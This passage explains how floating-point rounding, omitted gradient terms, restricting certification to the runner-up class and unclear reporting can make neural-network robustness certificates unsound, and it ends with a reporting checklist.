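An exact certifier can still issue false certificates, because the deployed network rounds its own calculations. Most networks use 32-bit or shorter floating-point numbers, and a 32-bit number keeps about seven significant digits. Rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount between two inputs, however close they are. The rounded network therefore has no Lipschitz constant, and we can't repair the certificate by choosing a larger L.

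*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* tested whether this matters for the verified certifier. On three normally trained 32-bit networks, a search found false certificates, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, an attack on the certified test images found none.

The result changed when an adversary could choose the weights. The paper added an offset of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, this hardly changes the scores, and the Lipschitz constant doesn't depend on offsets. But 32-bit numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, and rounding to them removes much of the detail in the small original values. The network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier still certified 9,549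 of the 10,000 images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of them, the attack found an image within that distance that the network classified differently. A similar change to the CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of those issued.

To make the certificate sound, the paper subtracts two rounding allowances from the computed margin g:

g − Lε − E_centre − E_ball > 0

E_centre bounds the rounding error in the margin at the certified input x, and E_ball bounds it at every other input within distance ε of x. We need both because the Lipschitz condition applies only to the exact network. The proof uses E_centre to bound the exact margin at x from the computed one, L to bound the exact margin at the changed input, and E_ball to bound the computed margin there.

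The allowances grow layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the incoming error by roughly its spectral norm and adds new rounding error in proportion to the size of the numbers it handles. A separate condition rules out numbers too large for the format. Running the network at the test image in 64-bit arithmetic tightens the allowances, because it replaces some worst-case values with measured ones. The shares of test images certified, whether or not the network classified them correctly, were:

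| Dataset | Radius | Assuming exact arithmetic | Allowing for rounding | Allowing for rounding, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The loss is large on CIFAR-10 because the rounding allowance grows with the length of the input vector, whereas Lε grows only with the radius. The input vector there is about 207 times as long as the radius. A network with the same hidden layers lost only 1.2 percentage points on a set of handwritten characters, where the ratio was 35. With 16-bit numbers, the method certified no inputs on any dataset.

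The paper proves these results with the Rocq proof assistant, but the Python program that produced the table is not verified. The theorem requires activations that floating-point arithmetic evaluates without rounding, such as ReLU, so it excludes tanh and the sigmoid, which curvature certificates use. The same three-step argument should work for a curvature certificate if we replace Lε with br + ½Kr², but we would also need to bound the rounding errors in the activations and in the computed slope b.

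### A missing gradient term

A certificate can also fail because its formula is wrong. The false radius of 0.0299 mentioned earlier came from a formula that Walter and colleagues published in 2026, and *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* reported the error that September. The formula uses the curvature of the loss with respect to the last layer's weights W. This curvature is relevant because the scores are Wh, where h is the vector of features entering the last layer, so any change in h has the same effect on the scores as some change in W.

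The formula left out the gradient on the grounds that training had reached a minimum, but a minimum of the average loss only requires the average gradient to be zero. The paper's counterexample has three training examples with the same input, x = 1. Two have label 1 and one has label 0, so the best fit gives label 1 a probability of 2/3. The three gradients cancel, but none is zero. For an example with label 1, the loss still rises at a rate of 0.231 as x decreases.

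With the gradient restored, the certified radius in feature space is the usual second-order radius, where b is the length of the loss gradient with respect to the features and the allowed rise in the loss, τ, replaces the margin. K, the bound on the second derivative of the loss, is a quarter of the squared distance between the two rows of W that are farthest apart. This bound holds because, with a softmax, the second derivative along a direction is the variance of the rows' components in that direction, weighted by the predicted probabilities, and a variance can't exceed a quarter of the squared range.

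In the counterexample, K is 0.12. For a tolerance τ of 0.0001, the repaired radius is 0.00043, about 1/69 of the false radius. We can also certify the class by setting τ to 0.288, the rise in loss at which the probability of label 1 falls to ½. The radius is then 0.99, just under the true distance of 1 to the decision boundary.

The omission matters in trained networks too. The paper reports a test on the last-layer features of 2,048 test images in five CIFAR-10 networks, with each feature vector moved in the direction of its loss gradient. For changes of 0.1% of the vector's length, the missing term was typically about 11 times the curvature term. With a tolerance of 0.1, the radius from curvature alone allowed the loss to rise by more than the tolerance in 24% of cases. The repaired bound held in every test, but it gives a radius for features. To get a radius for images, we must divide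 by a proven Lipschitz constant of the layers that compute the features.

We can check whether a second-order formula leaves out the gradient by setting K to zero. The radius should become g/b, or τ/b for a loss. If it becomes infinite even though b is positive, the gradient is missing.

### Rival classes and sample sizes

Singla and Feizi mostly certified against the runner-up alone, which is usually the closest rival on average. For their four-layer sigmoid network trained with CRT, the mean radius was 1.06 against the runner-up, 1.29 against a random class and 1.50 against the least likely class. But an average says little about a single image. Suppose an image has these two rivals:

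| Rival | Margin g | Slope b | Curvature K | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Third class | 1.5 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |

The runner-up has the smaller margin but the larger radius, because its margin falls more slowly. If we certified only against the runner-up, we would report a radius of 1.0, although the third class could take the lead at 0.5. The radius guaranteed against all rivals is therefore 0.5, and computing it requires a separate K for each rival.

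With many classes, we can save time by starting with the runner-up and skipping every rival whose Lipschitz radius g/L is at least the smallest radius found so far, since such a rival can't lower the final result.

Singla and Feizi applied the same restriction when they compared their method with randomized smoothing. They had the smoothed classifier choose between only two classes, so the comparison treats both methods alike but does not show how either would perform against all nine competing classes.

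The mean radii come from only 150 images, but the certified accuracies must come from a larger sample, because no whole number of images out of 150 gives a figure such as 69.79%. With 150 images, an accuracy near 50% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 8 percentage points on either side, compared with 1 point for 10,000 images.

Leaving out misclassified images also raises the mean. The two-layer CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training had a mean radius of 0.382 on correctly classified images, but its accuracy was 46%. If we count each misclassified image as zero, the mean falls to about 0.18.

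### What to report with the radius

A certified radius can't be interpreted without its norm and unit. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* divided its Euclidean radius by the square root of the number of inputs to compare its certificates with those of an ℓ∞ verifier, so 0.3 on MNIST became 0.0107. The resulting ℓ∞ box fits inside the Euclidean ball, so the ℓ∞ verifier had a smaller region to certify. For a particle-physics dataset, the paper gives a radius of 0.1 in standardised units, which readers can't convert into physical units without each feature's standard deviation.

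Preprocessing can also change the radius. If a system doubles the width and height of an image by repeating every pixel, each change appears four times and its Euclidean size doubles. A radius of 0.3 for the enlarged image is therefore 0.15 for the original.

Rounding pixels to 256 brightness levels is harder to account for because it is not Lipschitz. It can move each value by up to 1/510, which can shift a CIFAR-10 image by up to 0.109 in L2 distance. If the system rounds its input after an attacker has changed it, a certified radius of 0.141 guarantees robustness only to attacker changes of up to 0.032.

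We should also state whether the derivative bound is global or local, since a local bound certifies nothing outside its region. For randomized smoothing, we should report the noise level, the number of samples and the allowed chance of error. A 0.1% chance of error per image permits an average of ten false certificates in a test set of 10,000.

### Comparing the radius with an attack

If an attack succeeds inside the certified radius, the certificate is wrong for the attacked system. To detect rounding errors, we have to run the attack on the deployed network in its actual number format, and we should precisely recompute the size of the change to the input.

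A failed attack is weaker evidence. In the MNIST network with the large offsets, the search refuted only 24 of 9,549 certificates. A check of 100 randomly chosen certified images would have missed all 24 about 78% of the time.

A sound certificate can still leave many images undecided. For the CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 0.141, the exact-arithmetic certificate covers 46.1% of the test images, and attacks changed the class of 33.4%. The network may or may not be robust on the other 20.5%. This undecided share depends partly on the choice of attack, since PGD succeeded on 3,148 images and a stronger variant succeeded on those and 194 more.

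For individual images, we can divide the certified radius by the size of the smallest successful change found. A ratio near 1 means the certificate is almost exact, and a ratio above 1 means something is wrong. A small ratio can result from a loose bound or a weak attack.

### Checklist

1. Write down the complete system, including preprocessing, number format and any added noise.
2. Fix the norm, the input units and the set of inputs that the bound has to cover.
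3. Bound every spectral norm from above, and check the limits on the activation's derivatives.
4. Test the formula with K = 0 and the program with tied scores.
5. Compute the radius for every rival class, keep the smallest, and cap it at the edge of any local region.
6. Allow for rounding in the network, or state that the guarantee assumes exact arithmetic.
7. Attack the deployed system inside the certified radius, and investigate any success before using the certificate.
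8. Report certified accuracy on the full test set next to accuracy under attack at the same radius.
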